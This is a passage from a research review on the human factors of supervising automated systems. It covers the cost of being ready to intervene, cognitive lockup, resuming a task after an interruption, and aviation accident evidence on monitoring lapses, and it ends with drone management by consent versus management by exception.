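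Still, the result agrees with earlier work. Wilson and colleagues list five previous studies of simulated air traffic control, including one by Loft and Remington (2010), in which intending to do something later made participants worse at tasks such as conflict detection. Loft's review of this research, *Applying Psychological Science to Examine Prospective Memory in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, also reports that memory aids can reduce this effect.

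A loss of six percentage points would mean about one more missed load for a warehouse operator who faces 20 unsafe loads. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a standing duty with an obvious trigger. It may be about right just after a manager tells the operator to watch for a particular problem, such as a robot with a suspect brake, because that instruction is as recent and specific as those in the experiment.

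### More careful, or short of attention?

When people work more slowly with an intention in mind, they may have become more careful, or they may have less attention to give. Average response times don't reveal which, so Boag and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by fitting a mathematical model to a very large number of decisions.

Boag and colleagues asked 48 students to make 1,600 decisions each. In each one, two aircraft appeared on crossing paths, and the student had eight seconds to judge whether they would pass within five nautical miles of each other. In one decision out of five, the pair met a special condition, and the student had to press a "redirect" key instead. The easier condition was that either aircraft had a speed ending in 0 or 5. The harder one was that the difference between the two speeds ended in 7, so the student had to subtract one from the other. The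 researchers also varied the difficulty of the main task. In easy conflicts the aircraft came within one mile of each other, and in easy safe pairs they stayed at least nine miles apart, while the hard pairs passed at distances much closer to the five-mile limit.

| | Easier special condition | Harder special condition |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict judgements correct | 80.1% | 78.6% |
| Average time for a conflict judgement | 2.71 s | 3.35 s |
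| Special pairs redirected | 84.2% | 67.6% |
| Average time to redirect | 1.37 s | 2.79 s |

Students made ordinary judgements 0.64 seconds more slowly, and slightly less accurately, in the harder condition than in the easier one. Every condition included an intention, so the experiment measured only how much more a harder intention impaired performance than an easier one. Looking for speeds that end in 0 or 5 may itself have impaired performance a lot or not at all.

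The model treats each decision as a race:

1. When the aircraft appear, the person starts to gather evidence for three possible answers: "conflict", "no conflict" and "redirect".
2. The evidence for each answer grows at its own rate. If the aircraft are on course to pass very close together, the evidence for "conflict" grows quickly and the evidence for "no conflict" slowly.
3. Each answer has a threshold, which is the amount of evidence the person requires before giving it. People set their thresholds before the aircraft appear.
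4. The person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. Seeing the display and pressing the key add a little time, which the model estimates at 0.15 seconds.

A higher threshold means the person is being more cautious. A lower rate means they are taking in information less efficiently, and Boag and colleagues interpret this as a sign that they have less mental capacity available for the task.

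Ignoring random variation and the time to see and press, decision time is the threshold divided by the rate. With a threshold of 1.0 and a rate of 0.5 per second, a decision takes 1.0 ÷ 0.5 = 2.0 seconds. If the person becomes more cautious and raises the threshold to 1.2, it takes 1.2 ÷ 0.5 = 2.4 seconds. If the threshold stays at 1.0 but the rate falls to 0.417, it also takes about 2.4 seconds (1.0 ÷ 0.417), so decision time alone cannot distinguish the two changes.

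Errors help to distinguish them. In the model, the evidence for an answer can start above zero, by an amount that varies at random from one decision to the next. Suppose the evidence for the wrong answer starts at 0.22 and grows at 0.4 per second.

| | Right answer reaches its threshold | Wrong answer reaches its threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1.0 ÷ 0.5 = 2.00 s | 0.78 ÷ 0.4 = 1.95 s | Wrong answer |
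| Both thresholds rise to 1.2 | 1.2 ÷ 0.5 = 2.40 s | 0.98 ÷ 0.4 = 2.45 s | Right answer |
| Both rates fall by a sixth | 1.0 ÷ 0.417 = 2.40 s | 0.78 ÷ 0.333 = 2.34 s | Wrong answer |

More caution gives the right answer time to overcome the other answer's head start, whereas a person with less capacity takes just as long and still makes the mistake. Boag and colleagues therefore fitted the model to the errors and the whole spread of response times, as well as the averages.

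They found evidence of both changes. When the special condition was harder, students required more evidence before giving an ordinary answer, which left more time to notice that a pair was special. They also required less evidence before redirecting, and evidence for the ordinary answers grew more slowly overall. But the difference between how fast evidence grew for right and wrong answers, which plays a similar role to sensitivity, did not change reliably. According to the model, students with a harder intention mainly became slower at judging conflicts, rather than worse at telling them from safe pairs.

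It is harder to say which change mattered more. Boag and colleagues conclude that capacity did, partly because their model fitted much worse with the rates held constant than with the thresholds held constant. But they also held the rates constant across easy and hard conflicts, where evidence should grow differently, so some of the poorer fit has nothing to do with the intention. They also compared only versions of their own model, and they acknowledge that their results do not settle the long argument over whether attention is a limited supply.

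The two problems call for different remedies. An operator who has become too cautious might respond to clearer instructions about which task comes first, or to a stop that is easy to undo. An operator who lacks capacity would need fewer robots to watch, or a trigger that is easier to recognise. Telling her to hurry would lead to more mistakes. The two special conditions show how much the trigger can matter. "Stop if the red light comes on" resembles the easier condition, and "stop if the two temperature readings drift too far apart" resembles the harder one.

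Whether capacity runs short probably depends on how demanding the rest of the work is. In simple laboratory tasks, such as deciding whether a string of letters is a word, earlier versions of this analysis mostly showed extra caution and little sign of lost capacity. In *Cognitive control and capacity for prospective memory in complex dynamic environments*, Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2019) found that people doing simulated air traffic control first used more capacity as demands rose. The intention and the ongoing work took capacity from each other only once total demand exceeded what people could supply. People also became less cautious under severe time pressure.

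So being responsible for a stop button might not affect the warehouse operator's performance on an easy morning, but it might hurt it during the afternoon rush, when an accident is also more likely. Even a quiet shift doesn't necessarily leave the operator with much spare attention. The drivers who watched for dangerous cars in a simulated self-driving car rated the task as mentally demanding, even though they had only a button to press.

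### Slowing down in case of a stop

Research on stopping more closely matches one part of an intervention duty. In the stop-signal task, people respond to a simple signal as fast as they can, but on some trials a second signal means they should cancel the response. van den Wildenberg, Ridderinkhof and Wylie (2022), in *Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control*, describe this as a race between going and stopping, in which a slower response gives stopping more time to win. People who expect a stop signal tend to slow their ordinary responses in advance, even when the experimenter tells them not to. Psychologists call this proactive slowing.

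*Proactively Adjusting Stopping* (Doekemeijer, Dewulf and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments, with 41 and 46 students, that measured how being ready to stop affects people when they don't have to. On each trial, an arrow appeared on the screen and the student had to press the matching arrow key, unless a red box then appeared around the arrow. The box appeared in 20% of trials in some blocks and 50% in others, and the students knew which kind of block they were in.

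| | Stops in 20% of trials | Stops in 50% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Average ordinary response, first experiment | 427 ms | 500 ms |
| Average ordinary response, second experiment | 430 ms | 521 ms |
| Wrong key, first experiment | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| No response when one was due, first experiment | 0.8% | 2.9% |

When stops were common, the students responded 73 milliseconds more slowly in one experiment and 91 in the other. In both experiments, they pressed the wrong key less often but more often failed to respond at all. They also stopped about 12 milliseconds faster. Being ready to stop therefore improved stopping slightly but somewhat impaired the ordinary task.

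Both kinds of block included stops, but other experiments have compared the same task with and without them. In *Proactive and reactive inhibitory control in eating disorders*, participants did blocks in which 0%, 15%, 25% or 35% of trials required a stop. They responded fastest when no stops could occur, and more slowly as stops became more likely. *The role of the SLC6A3 3’ UTR VNTR in nicotine effects* also reports slower responses in a stop-signal task than in a plain choice task. Doing two tasks at once could explain part of that difference, but the paper attributes more of it to a deliberate change of strategy.

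These experiments are good evidence that people change how they do their ordinary work when they know they may have to stop. Much of what else they found does not transfer to slow supervisory work. A delay of a tenth of a second is large for someone who normally responds in less than half a second, but trivial for an operator who has half a minute to notice a swaying load. The slowing also depends on how often people expect to stop. The lowest rate above zero in these experiments was 15%, or about one trial in seven, while an operator may go for weeks without an emergency. If the slowing keeps shrinking as stops become rarer, such an operator may hardly slow down at all.

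The operator's action also differs from the one studied in the laboratory. People in the laboratory hold back a movement of their own, so moving more slowly gives them more time to stop. An operator stops a robot by making a movement, so being slow beforehand doesn't help her. The laboratory results fit her work better if she has to approve each route before a robot sets off. Because she might have to refuse, she has a reason to hesitate over every route, including the great majority that turn out to be fine.

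### The missing comparison

A clean test would change only the supervisor's authority to intervene, but the experiments that come closest change something else as well.

In *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, Willems and Truitt (1999) compared active control with monitoring among 16 working controllers. Each controller did four half-hour simulations. In two, they directed the traffic as they would at work. In the other two, the aircraft kept themselves apart and the controllers were told just to monitor. Each job had a busy version, in which a new aircraft arrived about every minute, and a quieter version, in which one arrived about every two minutes.

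Every few minutes, an experimenter telephoned the controllers with a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher. Controllers took longer to answer when they were monitoring, especially in heavy traffic, which suggests poorer situation awareness. They also remembered fewer aircraft positions correctly at the end. They rated their workload as lower while monitoring and did not think their awareness had suffered.

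The controllers could still use all the normal functions of their workstations while monitoring, so the experiment took away their work but not their means to intervene. It suggests that having those means does not keep a person as well informed as using them. But it can't show whether being ready to intervene reduces awareness, because everyone who monitored the traffic was able to intervene. Controllers who could only watch might have been even less aware of the traffic, or slightly more.

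A proper test could give both groups the same button, but have it send a report for one group and stop the robot for the other. If remembering the duty to intervene takes up mental capacity, people with the stop button should be slower to notice faults or less able to recognise them, especially when they are busy. If they are only worried about stopping the robot needlessly, they should instead need stronger evidence before they press the button. If the authority to stop the robot makes them feel more responsible, they might look away less and do better than people who can only report.

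The experiment would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 88% to 82%, by the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need to observe about 550 faults in each group, even if every observation were independent. They could easily reach that number by showing each person dozens of faults, but then they would no longer be studying a duty that people hardly ever use. With a single failure per person, as in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, they would need about 1,100 people.

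## What goes unwatched during an intervention, and how long does recovery take?

While a supervisor deals with one fault, she tends to leave other faults waiting, sometimes even after noticing them. Afterwards she usually resumes her earlier task within seconds, but she may need minutes to regain a full picture of the system. Researchers can demonstrate these effects more easily than the burden of staying ready to intervene, because they can compare people who are interrupted with people who aren't. In most of these experiments, though, the experimenter chose when to interrupt, whereas a supervisor has some choice about when to intervene.

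### From the first sign to the last check

Suppose the load on Robot 3 starts to sway. The warehouse operator has to notice it, work out the cause, stop the robot or take the joystick, check that the load has settled, and go back to the other five robots. Spacecraft crews go through similar steps when equipment fails, and NASA researchers have timed some of these steps.

People dealing with one fault may not notice a second. Hayashi, Ravinder and colleagues (2009) explain in *Evaluating Fault Management Operations Concepts for Next-Generation Spacecraft* that one failure on the space shuttle often set off a cascade of alarms, because equipment downstream of the broken part also gave abnormal readings. The crew had to find the original fault among the messages. In an earlier simulator study, crews from the astronaut office failed to recognise 30% of the problems in the hardest scenarios, where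 several unrelated faults occurred close together, and 10% with redesigned displays. Some of the missed faults probably looked like further symptoms of a fault the crew already knew about.

In the same study, the slowest quarter of diagnoses averaged almost two minutes with the old displays and 76 seconds with the new ones.

Hayashi and colleagues then measured how handling faults affects other monitoring. Eight trained operators handled faults during simulated launches of the Orion spacecraft while watching the main flight display for occasional colour changes. One set of tools left most of the diagnosis to the operator. The other named the fault and opened the right checklist, which saved about 19 seconds on the diagnosis and another 20 on finding the checklist. Much of the time saved was reading time, as operators spent 31 seconds on fault messages and menus with the simpler tools and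 11 with the more automated ones.

An eye tracker showed that the operators regularly interrupted their fault work to look at the flight display. When they had more automated help, they did this more often and missed fewer colour changes. So operators can still check other displays during an intervention, but they do so less often, and they seem to check even less when a fault takes more thought. However, the study had only eight operators, and they were instructed to watch the flight display. Operators without that instruction may look at it less.

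How long the operator looks away from the other robots depends on the kind of intervention. Pressing a stop button takes only a moment, but if she drives Robot 3 by joystick, she looks away for as long as she is driving.

Checking that an intervention worked is a separate step, and it is easy to overlook. An astronaut who had thrown a switch on the shuttle still had to look at an indicator or a sensor reading to confirm that it had worked, then go back to a paper checklist and remember which step came next. In one simulated helium leak, several participants never reached the last step of the procedure, which was set apart from the others on the list, even though their training had stressed it. An operator who has confirmed that the load has stopped swaying may likewise forget that Robot 3 is still paused in the middle of an aisle.

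### One fault at a time

The best-known study of people handling more than one fault is by Neville Moray and I. Rotenberg (1989), who recorded participants' eye movements and control actions as they supervised a simulated thermal-hydraulic plant, which moves heat by pumping fluid. The plant had four subsystems. In one scenario, only one subsystem developed a fault. In another, a second developed a fault before the participant could have dealt with the first.

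*Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* (Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, 2010) reports that participants turned their attention to the second fault much later than to the first. Moray and Rotenberg called this tendency to deal with disturbances one at a time "cognitive lockup" and attributed it to people's limited capacity to process information.

Eye movements can show when a person turned to the second fault, but they are less useful for explaining the delay. Two later studies suggest that limited capacity is only part of the reason. Kerstholt and colleagues (1996) also had people supervise four subsystems, but let them stabilise a deteriorating subsystem and return to it later. Most participants never used this option and handled the faults in turn. A pause button may therefore not solve the problem, because these participants had something very like one.

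Meij (2004) asked people to fight fires on a simulated ship. When a second fire broke out, they detected it but left it burning until they had put out the first. Making the fires harder to diagnose should have worsened this lockup if it came from a shortage of capacity, but it did not. Meij concluded that people were making a biased decision to stay with the first fire. They were more willing to switch when the benefits obviously outweighed the drawbacks, but some stayed even then.

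Schreuder and Mioch (2011), in *The effect of time pressure and task completion*, used a similar task to test whether 46 people would leave an ordinary fire when an urgent one broke out. To find out how to fight a fire, participants asked up to four questions, such as whether anyone was injured. Each answer took four seconds for an ordinary fire and one second for an urgent fire. They then chose one of seven actions, and a wrong choice froze the system for seven seconds. Participants were more likely to stay with the ordinary fire if they had almost finished with it. They were less likely to stay when they did the tasks a second time, which suggests that even a little practice with overlapping faults may help.

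Time pressure made no difference in this experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the model that Mioch and colleagues had published a year earlier. In that model, every task has a priority, which rises as the task waits. A person changes tasks only when the waiting task's priority exceeds the current task's priority plus a switching cost. Suppose Robot 3 has a priority of 5, while Robot 5 starts at 4 and gains a point every ten seconds. With no switching cost, the operator would turn to Robot 5 after about ten seconds. With a switching cost of 2, it would take about 30. The model raises the switching cost when the work would fill more than three-quarters of the time available, so people in a hurry should get stuck on a task more often. The effect of time pressure is still an open question, since *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, a study of 85 people, cites earlier research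 in which it did affect lockup, and in which people differed a great deal from one another.

Finishing the first job is sometimes the right choice. If Robot 3 needs five more seconds and Robot 5 won't block the aisle for another minute, the operator should finish with Robot 3 so that she doesn't have to work out later where she left off. Wickens, who developed multiple-resource theory, defines attentional tunnelling as staying with one source of information, one explanation or one task for longer than is sensible, given the expected consequences of neglecting the others. Deciding whether a delay counts as tunnelling therefore requires some idea of its possible consequences. Tunnelling can also occur without a second fault. An operator who is sure that Robot 3 has a bad wheel may keep examining the wheel while the camera shows a pallet coming apart.

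### Looking without taking in

Researchers often use eye movements to measure what a supervisor is monitoring, but a person can look straight at a fault and still do nothing about it. There are at least three ways for a fault on Robot 5 to go unanswered while the operator is busy with Robot 3:

| What the operator does | What an eye tracker records | What she could say if someone asked her at once |
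|---|---|---|
| Never looks at Robot 5 | No glance | Nothing about Robot 5 |
| Looks at Robot 5 but takes nothing in | A glance | That she looked, but not what was wrong |
| Sees the fault and leaves it for later | A glance | What was wrong, and that she means to deal with it |

Meij's participants had seen the fires they left unattended, so a louder alarm might not have helped much. They might have done better with a display that showed which fire was more dangerous. The NASA operators probably missed colour changes partly because they looked at the flight display less often, and a quicker diagnosis did help them. The drivers who crashed on the test track don't fit neatly into the table, because they apparently saw the obstacle but didn't realise they had to act.

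Eye-tracking data are therefore good evidence that a supervisor did not look at something, but a recorded glance is much weaker evidence that she was monitoring it. A study that counts only glances will tend to underestimate how much goes unwatched during an intervention.

### Picking up the old task

Once Robot 3 is safe, the operator has to remember what she was doing before. The leading account of how people manage this is the memory-for-goals theory of Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton (2002), which Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) tested in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*. A goal here can be as small as "check the load on Robot 5 next". Every goal in memory has a level of activation, and whichever goal is most active at a given moment directs what the person does. Thinking of a goal raises its activation, and leaving it alone lets the activation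 decay. In Altmann and Trafton's simplified formula,

activation = ln(n ÷ √T)

where n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind and T is the number of seconds since the goal was formed. Suppose the operator has had the intention to check Robot 5 for 20 seconds, and has thought of it ten times, when Robot 3 needs her.

| | n | T | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she turns to Robot 3 | 10 | 20 | 0.80 |
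| After 15 seconds away | 10 | 35 | 0.52 |
| After 60 seconds away | 10 | 80 | 0.11 |
| After 60 seconds away, with five reminders to herself | 15 | 80 | 0.52 |
| After three minutes away | 10 | 200 | −0.35 |

The goal's activation decays fastest at the start. Five reminders during a minute's absence leave the goal about as active as it would have been after 15 seconds without any. The less active the goal, the longer the operator takes to retrieve it. If another goal is more active, she won't retrieve this one unless something in front of her brings it back. Altmann and Trafton call this priming. A flashing icon for Robot 5 could prime the goal.

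The resumption lag, the time from the end of the interruption to the first action on the old task, should therefore depend on how long the interruption lasts, how much spare thought it leaves for remembering the old task, and what cues the person finds on returning. The effect of length was not found at first. In 1989, Gillie and Broadbent interrupted people playing a computer game, and neither 30 seconds nor two and three-quarter minutes of arithmetic did any measurable harm. Monk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Gillie and Broadbent measured performance on the whole task, which could easily hide a delay of a second or two on return. Most of the decay may also have happened within 30 seconds, so a longer interruption would add little.

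Experiments with shorter interruptions and a finer measure agree better with the theory. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people solving a puzzle and found that they took longer to make their next move after 18 seconds away than after six. In three experiments by Monk and colleagues, people programmed a simulated video recorder and were frequently interrupted for up to a minute. Longer interruptions and more demanding ones both lengthened the resumption lag. The effect of length depended on how demanding the interruption was, as one would expect if people use easy moments to remind themselves of what they were doing.

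Dodhia and Dismukes (2009), in *Interruptions Create Prospective Memory Tasks*, propose three reasons why people fail to resume a task after an interruption. The interruption often takes their attention so abruptly that they never form a clear intention to come back. When it ends, new demands leave them little time to notice reminders. And the end of the interruption is not a distinctive event, so it doesn't cue them to resume. All three reasons apply to an operator who jumps up because a load is about to fall, then finds two robots waiting for instructions.

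She may also forget to finish the intervention. People tend to forget a step that comes after they have achieved their main aim, such as taking the original out of a photocopier. According to a separate theory by Byrne and Bovair (1997), the main goal keeps the smaller ones active only until the person achieves it. Ratwani and Trafton (2011), in *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors*, describe this theory and give a much worse example. In January 2005, a crew finished its day's work on a railway track and forgot to set a switch back to the main line. A freight train carrying chlorine then ran onto the wrong track and hit a standing train, and nine people died. Restarting a paused robot or turning an alarm back on is the same kind of step, because it comes after the emergency is over.

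### Returning to a scene that has moved on

An automated system keeps running while its operator attends to something else, whereas a half-programmed video recorder stays as it was until the person comes back. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers about 40 metres in 27 seconds, so even an operator who remembers exactly where Robot 5 was will look for it in the wrong place.

*Remembering to execute deferred tasks in simulated air traffic control* (Wilson, Farrell and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with 60 students in each. The students did their ordinary air traffic work and had to remember two other tasks: returning to a conflict between two aircraft that they had to leave unresolved at first, and pressing an unusual key to hand off a particular aircraft. On some trials, an interruption then replaced the display for 27 seconds with a blank screen, a demanding memory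 exercise or a second sector of airspace to control.

| | Returning to the conflict | Unusual handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | Slower than with no interruption | No effect |
| Memory exercise | No slower than after a blank screen | No effect |
| Second sector of airspace | No slower than after a blank screen, but students more often failed to return at all | No effect |

According to the memory-for-goals theory, the memory exercise should have made things worse because it left the students no spare attention for reminding themselves of their goals. Monk and colleagues had found this effect with the video recorder. *On the Nature of Interruptions in Complex Dynamic Tasks* (Wilson, Farrell and colleagues, 2016), a conference report on an experiment of the same design, suggests that the students mainly needed time to work out how the traffic had moved. A blank screen hides that movement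 as completely as a memory exercise does. If so, a display that points out what has changed will help a returning supervisor more than self-reminders will.

Controlling aircraft in a second sector made students more likely to forget the conflict, whereas a blank screen did not. An analysis of their response times suggested that they had forgotten it rather than responded very slowly. This is the most worrying result for supervisors, because an intervention usually resembles the monitoring it interrupts. An operator who drives Robot 3 past other robots has to remember positions and routes that are easy to confuse with those of Robot 5. However, the students had little training, and Wilson said in an interview for *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory* (Dolan, 2018) that expert controllers would forget far less often.

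The unusual handoff is the clearest exception to the rule that interruptions do harm. The students in the conference report used the wrong key 31% of the time, about equally often with and without an interruption. They may have had time to recover, since the handoff came about a minute after the display returned. But when Wilson and colleagues later had some aircraft ready for handoff as soon as the interruption ended, students still made no more errors than without one (p = .94).

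The display is a better explanation. The aircraft stayed on the screen and flashed when it was ready, which prompted the students at the right moment, but nothing flashed to remind them of the conflict. However, the two tasks also differed in difficulty, and no condition removed the flashing, so the experiments don't prove that the prompt protected the handoffs. A designer could still reasonably start with a flashing prompt. If Robot 5's icon flashes until the operator has dealt with it, she may need to remember much less.

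### How much awareness does a phone call cost?

*Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is also about air traffic control. The participants were 44 men who had just finished a four-year course in air traffic management. Each had to guide five simulated aircraft to a safe landing. For 22 of them, the telephone rang as the third aircraft began its final approach. They spent about 15 seconds taking a message about a change to the laboratory's schedule and passing it on to the experimenter. The other 22 were not interrupted.

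After the fifth landing, everyone rated three things on scales 100 millimetres long: how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had to give, and how well they understood what was going on. The score for situation awareness is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

The group interrupted by a 15-second phone call averaged 73.18, and the other group averaged 86.36. The difference is about one standard deviation (d = −1.01, p < .01), which psychologists count as a large effect and which is surprising for such a short interruption.

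The formula may explain part of it. Suppose a controller rates understanding at 80, demand at 60 and supply at 65, for a score of 85. If a phone call makes the work feel busier and the demand rating rises to 73, the score drops to 72, even if the controller still knows where every aircraft is. Self-ratings can mislead in other ways too. In the later experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 70% of students said the interruption had made the unusual handoff harder than any other task, although it had no measurable effect on their handoffs. The comparison between the groups is also imperfect, because the uninterrupted group answered a phone call too, and the paper does not make clear when.

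A second experiment, with 80 graduates, varied both the main task and the interruption. Half guided aircraft on the screen and half talked to a pilot by radio. They were interrupted either by the phone call or by a drawing of a tree in which they had 15 seconds to find at least nine hidden faces.

| Main task | Awareness after the phone call | Awareness after the picture search |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding aircraft on screen | 72.25 | 50.25 |
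| Talking to a pilot by radio | 66.50 | 74.50 |

The picture search did more harm to the visual task, and the phone call to the spoken one. If the picture search had simply been harder, it should have lowered both scores. Multiple-resource theory predicts this pattern, which suggests that a phone call is less disruptive than most interventions. An operator who takes over a robot uses her eyes, so the score of 50 may be closer to her case than the 72. There was no uninterrupted group this time, and the scores are again ratings of how aware people felt.

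Because the ratings came only at the end, neither experiment shows how long the loss lasted. The Australian Psychological Society cites evidence that an interruption can disrupt the work of people with complex displays, such as en-route air traffic controllers, for several minutes after the interruption ends. This is compatible with resumption lags of a few seconds, because an operator who clicks on Robot 5 two seconds after letting go of the joystick may still not know where the other four robots are. For supervisors, the more useful measure would be the time until they detect faults as well as they did before the intervention.

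### Choosing the moment

The experimenter chose when the telephone, the blank screen and the second sector interrupted people. A supervisor who decides to intervene can sometimes prepare, by finishing a round of checks before she picks up the joystick or by pausing Robot 5 first if it looks doubtful. Intervening may also keep her partly informed, since she can see what else is in an aisle while driving Robot 3 down it, which she couldn't do by reading a message about next week's schedule.

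Evidence that preparing for an interruption helps is mixed. Wilson and colleagues gave students either 10 or 50 seconds between the handoff instruction and the interruption, and the longer interval did not protect their memory of the instruction. *Cue utilisation and interruptions in high risk, high consequence environments*, a thesis, tested students on a simulated rail control task. A warning that an interruption was coming helped students resume faster only if they were good at using predictive patterns in the task. Performance also held up after breaks in which students had a chance to keep the task in mind. A quiet pause is therefore probably much less harmful than an intervention of the same length.

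A supervisor who decides when to start an intervention usually also decides when to stop, and so risks staying too long. A phone call ends when the caller hangs up, but nobody tells the operator that she has spent long enough on Robot 3. The fire-fighting experiments suggest that she'll be most reluctant to leave just before she finishes.

Researchers could separate these effects by pairing operators. One would take over robots whenever she judged it necessary, and the other would have to take over the same robots at the same moments. If choosing helps, the first operator should return to monitoring faster and miss fewer faults on the other robots. Many interventions fall between the two. When a load starts swaying, for example, the operator can choose when to step in, but only within a few seconds at most. Results from experiments with imposed interruptions probably apply to emergency stops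 and forced takeovers, but they probably overestimate the disruption when an operator can check the other five robots before pausing one.

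## What does aviation show about combining monitoring with intervention?

Accident reports show that pilots dealing with a fault sometimes stop watching where the aircraft is going, and that people have died as a result. The reports are weak evidence on whether a duty to intervene makes pilots worse at monitoring in ordinary flight, because investigators study flights that went wrong and every airline pilot has the duty. Experiments with drones and with airliners flown by a single pilot allow closer comparisons, but most are small.

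### The pilot who watches

An airline crew has a pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path by hand or through the autopilot, and a pilot monitoring, who checks the path, the instruments and the other pilot's actions. The captain and first officer usually take turns in these roles, so the first officer often monitors the captain.

When the speed, height or heading is wrong, the pilot monitoring has to say so, often with a single word such as "speed". If the pilot flying doesn't respond, the pilot monitoring challenges again more firmly, and takes the controls if the danger remains. Most interventions in a cockpit are therefore spoken. They take a second and need no manual skill, but the pilot monitoring risks wrongly correcting a colleague, who may be senior.

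The pilot monitoring usually also talks to air traffic control, reads out checklists, enters route changes in the flight computer, and deals with paperwork and calls from the cabin. Several of these tasks require looking down, away from the instruments that show the flight path.

### A burnt-out bulb over the Everglades

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and tried to find out whether the wheel or the light was at fault. The captain and first officer worked on the light fitting, and the flight engineer went down into a compartment under the cockpit to look at the wheel.

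While they did this, unaware that the wheel was already down, one of the pilots probably nudged the control column, which turned off the autopilot's altitude hold, and the aircraft began to sink slowly. A half-second chime sounded when it had dropped 250 feet, but nobody reacted. About a minute and a half later it hit the ground, and 101 of the 176 people aboard died.

The investigators concluded that the crew had failed to watch the flight instruments for the last four minutes. This looks like cognitive lockup, except that it affected several people at once. Having a second and a third crew member did not prevent it, because they all joined in the same repair and nobody kept the job of watching the altitude.

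The crash also depended on other conditions. The autopilot stopped holding altitude without a clear warning, the chime was short, and the swamp below was dark. A controller who saw a radar reading of 900 feet asked only how things were coming along. A change in any one of these might have prevented the crash. The investigation gives good reason to believe that distraction was necessary for this accident, but one accident can't show how much distraction raises the risk on other flights.

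### Counting the errors that nobody caught

Reviews of many accidents should provide better evidence. The best known is *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency examined 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part, and looked for "monitoring/challenging" errors, in which one crew member failed to catch or question another's mistake.

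| What the NTSB counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or challenging errors, among all crew errors | 70 | 302 | 23% |
| Accidents with at least one such error | 31 | 37 | 84% |
| Monitoring or challenging errors that let through a mistake that helped cause the accident | 65 | 70 | 93% |

The last row combines two figures that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes from the review. Of the errors, 53 left uncorrected a mistake that the NTSB listed as a cause, and 12 left uncorrected one that it listed as contributing. In one accident, the captain did not relate the remaining fuel to the time and distance to the airport, and the rest of the crew did not make up for it.

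Smaller reviews have similar findings. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues cite an International Civil Aviation Organization study of 24 accidents in which crews flew towards the ground without losing control of the aircraft. In half of them, the crew had not monitored properly.

The 84% figure applies only to accidents that the NTSB selected because the crew was involved, and many accidents have other causes. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, looked at 169 accidents involving the ten largest US airlines between 1983 and 1995 and attributed about 30% of them partly to the pilots' performance.

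The selection also leaves out mistakes that pilots caught. When a first officer notices that the fuel is low and says so, the aircraft lands safely and the NTSB has no accident to investigate. A collection of accidents will therefore contain many uncaught mistakes even if pilots catch nearly all mistakes.

We can't tell whether poor monitoring raises the risk without also knowing how common it is on flights that end safely. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), observers sat behind the pilots on 60 ordinary airline flights and recorded 899 departures from procedure. Of these, 391 concerned monitoring, or about 6.5 per flight. In 211 of the monitoring cases a pilot made a required callout late or not at all, in 132 a pilot skipped a check, and in 48 a pilot was not watching the aircraft's state or position.

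An invented calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that some monitoring lapse occurs in 84% of accidents and on 5% of safe flights. A flight with a lapse would then be about 100 times as likely to end in an accident as a flight without one, since (0.84 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.16 ÷ 0.95) is about 100. If the same lapse occurs on 80% of safe flights, it would be only about 1.3 times as likely. The observers found minor lapses to be very common, so the ratio for a late callout may be closer to 1.3. But the observers and the NTSB counted different things, and a late callout matters much less than failing to notice that the fuel is running out.

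The NTSB also could not always tell from accident records whether a crew member had missed a colleague's mistake or had noticed it and kept quiet, because both leave the same evidence in the wreckage and often on the voice recording. Missing the mistake is a failure of monitoring, which fewer distractions might prevent. A crew member who noticed it and kept quiet was monitoring well but failed to intervene. That silence may reflect a high criterion for speaking up, since a first officer might want to be very sure before contradicting a captain, and it calls for different training.

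### Attention elsewhere, or a mode misunderstood?

*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, discusses a later review by a US industry and government safety team. The review covered 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of basic facts such as their airspeed or how steeply they were banking. Before all 18, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path. Sometimes a pilot had chosen to do something else, such as paperwork, and sometimes a pilot was disoriented.

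The count of 18 out of 18 is not conclusive, because the team had picked events in which awareness failed, and a lapse of attention was likely to turn up in most of them. The analyses also found other contributing causes, including badly designed alerts, faulty sensor data and pilots who did not understand the automation.

An experiment that Mumaw and Billman describe shows that pilots can misunderstand what the autopilot is doing even when they are paying attention. Sarter and colleagues (2007) put 20 pilots in a simulated Boeing 747-400 and set the autopilot to a mode in which it would not start the descent at the planned point. Only four pilots made sure the autopilot was in the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked directly at the indication of the wrong mode but did nothing. Many of the pilots who missed the descent were surprised that it had not started.

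Watching more often would not have helped those nine. They resemble the drivers on the test track who saw the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it. An accident investigator with only the flight recorder would probably have attributed all 16 cases to poor monitoring.

### Approving a strike or vetoing it

Drones let researchers vary the supervisor's power to intervene, which they can't do on a passenger flight. Researchers have focused mostly on two arrangements. Under management by consent, the computer proposes an action and waits for the operator to approve it. Under management by exception, the computer acts unless the operator objects. If the operator isn't paying attention, the computer's actions are delayed under management by consent but go ahead unchecked under management by exception.

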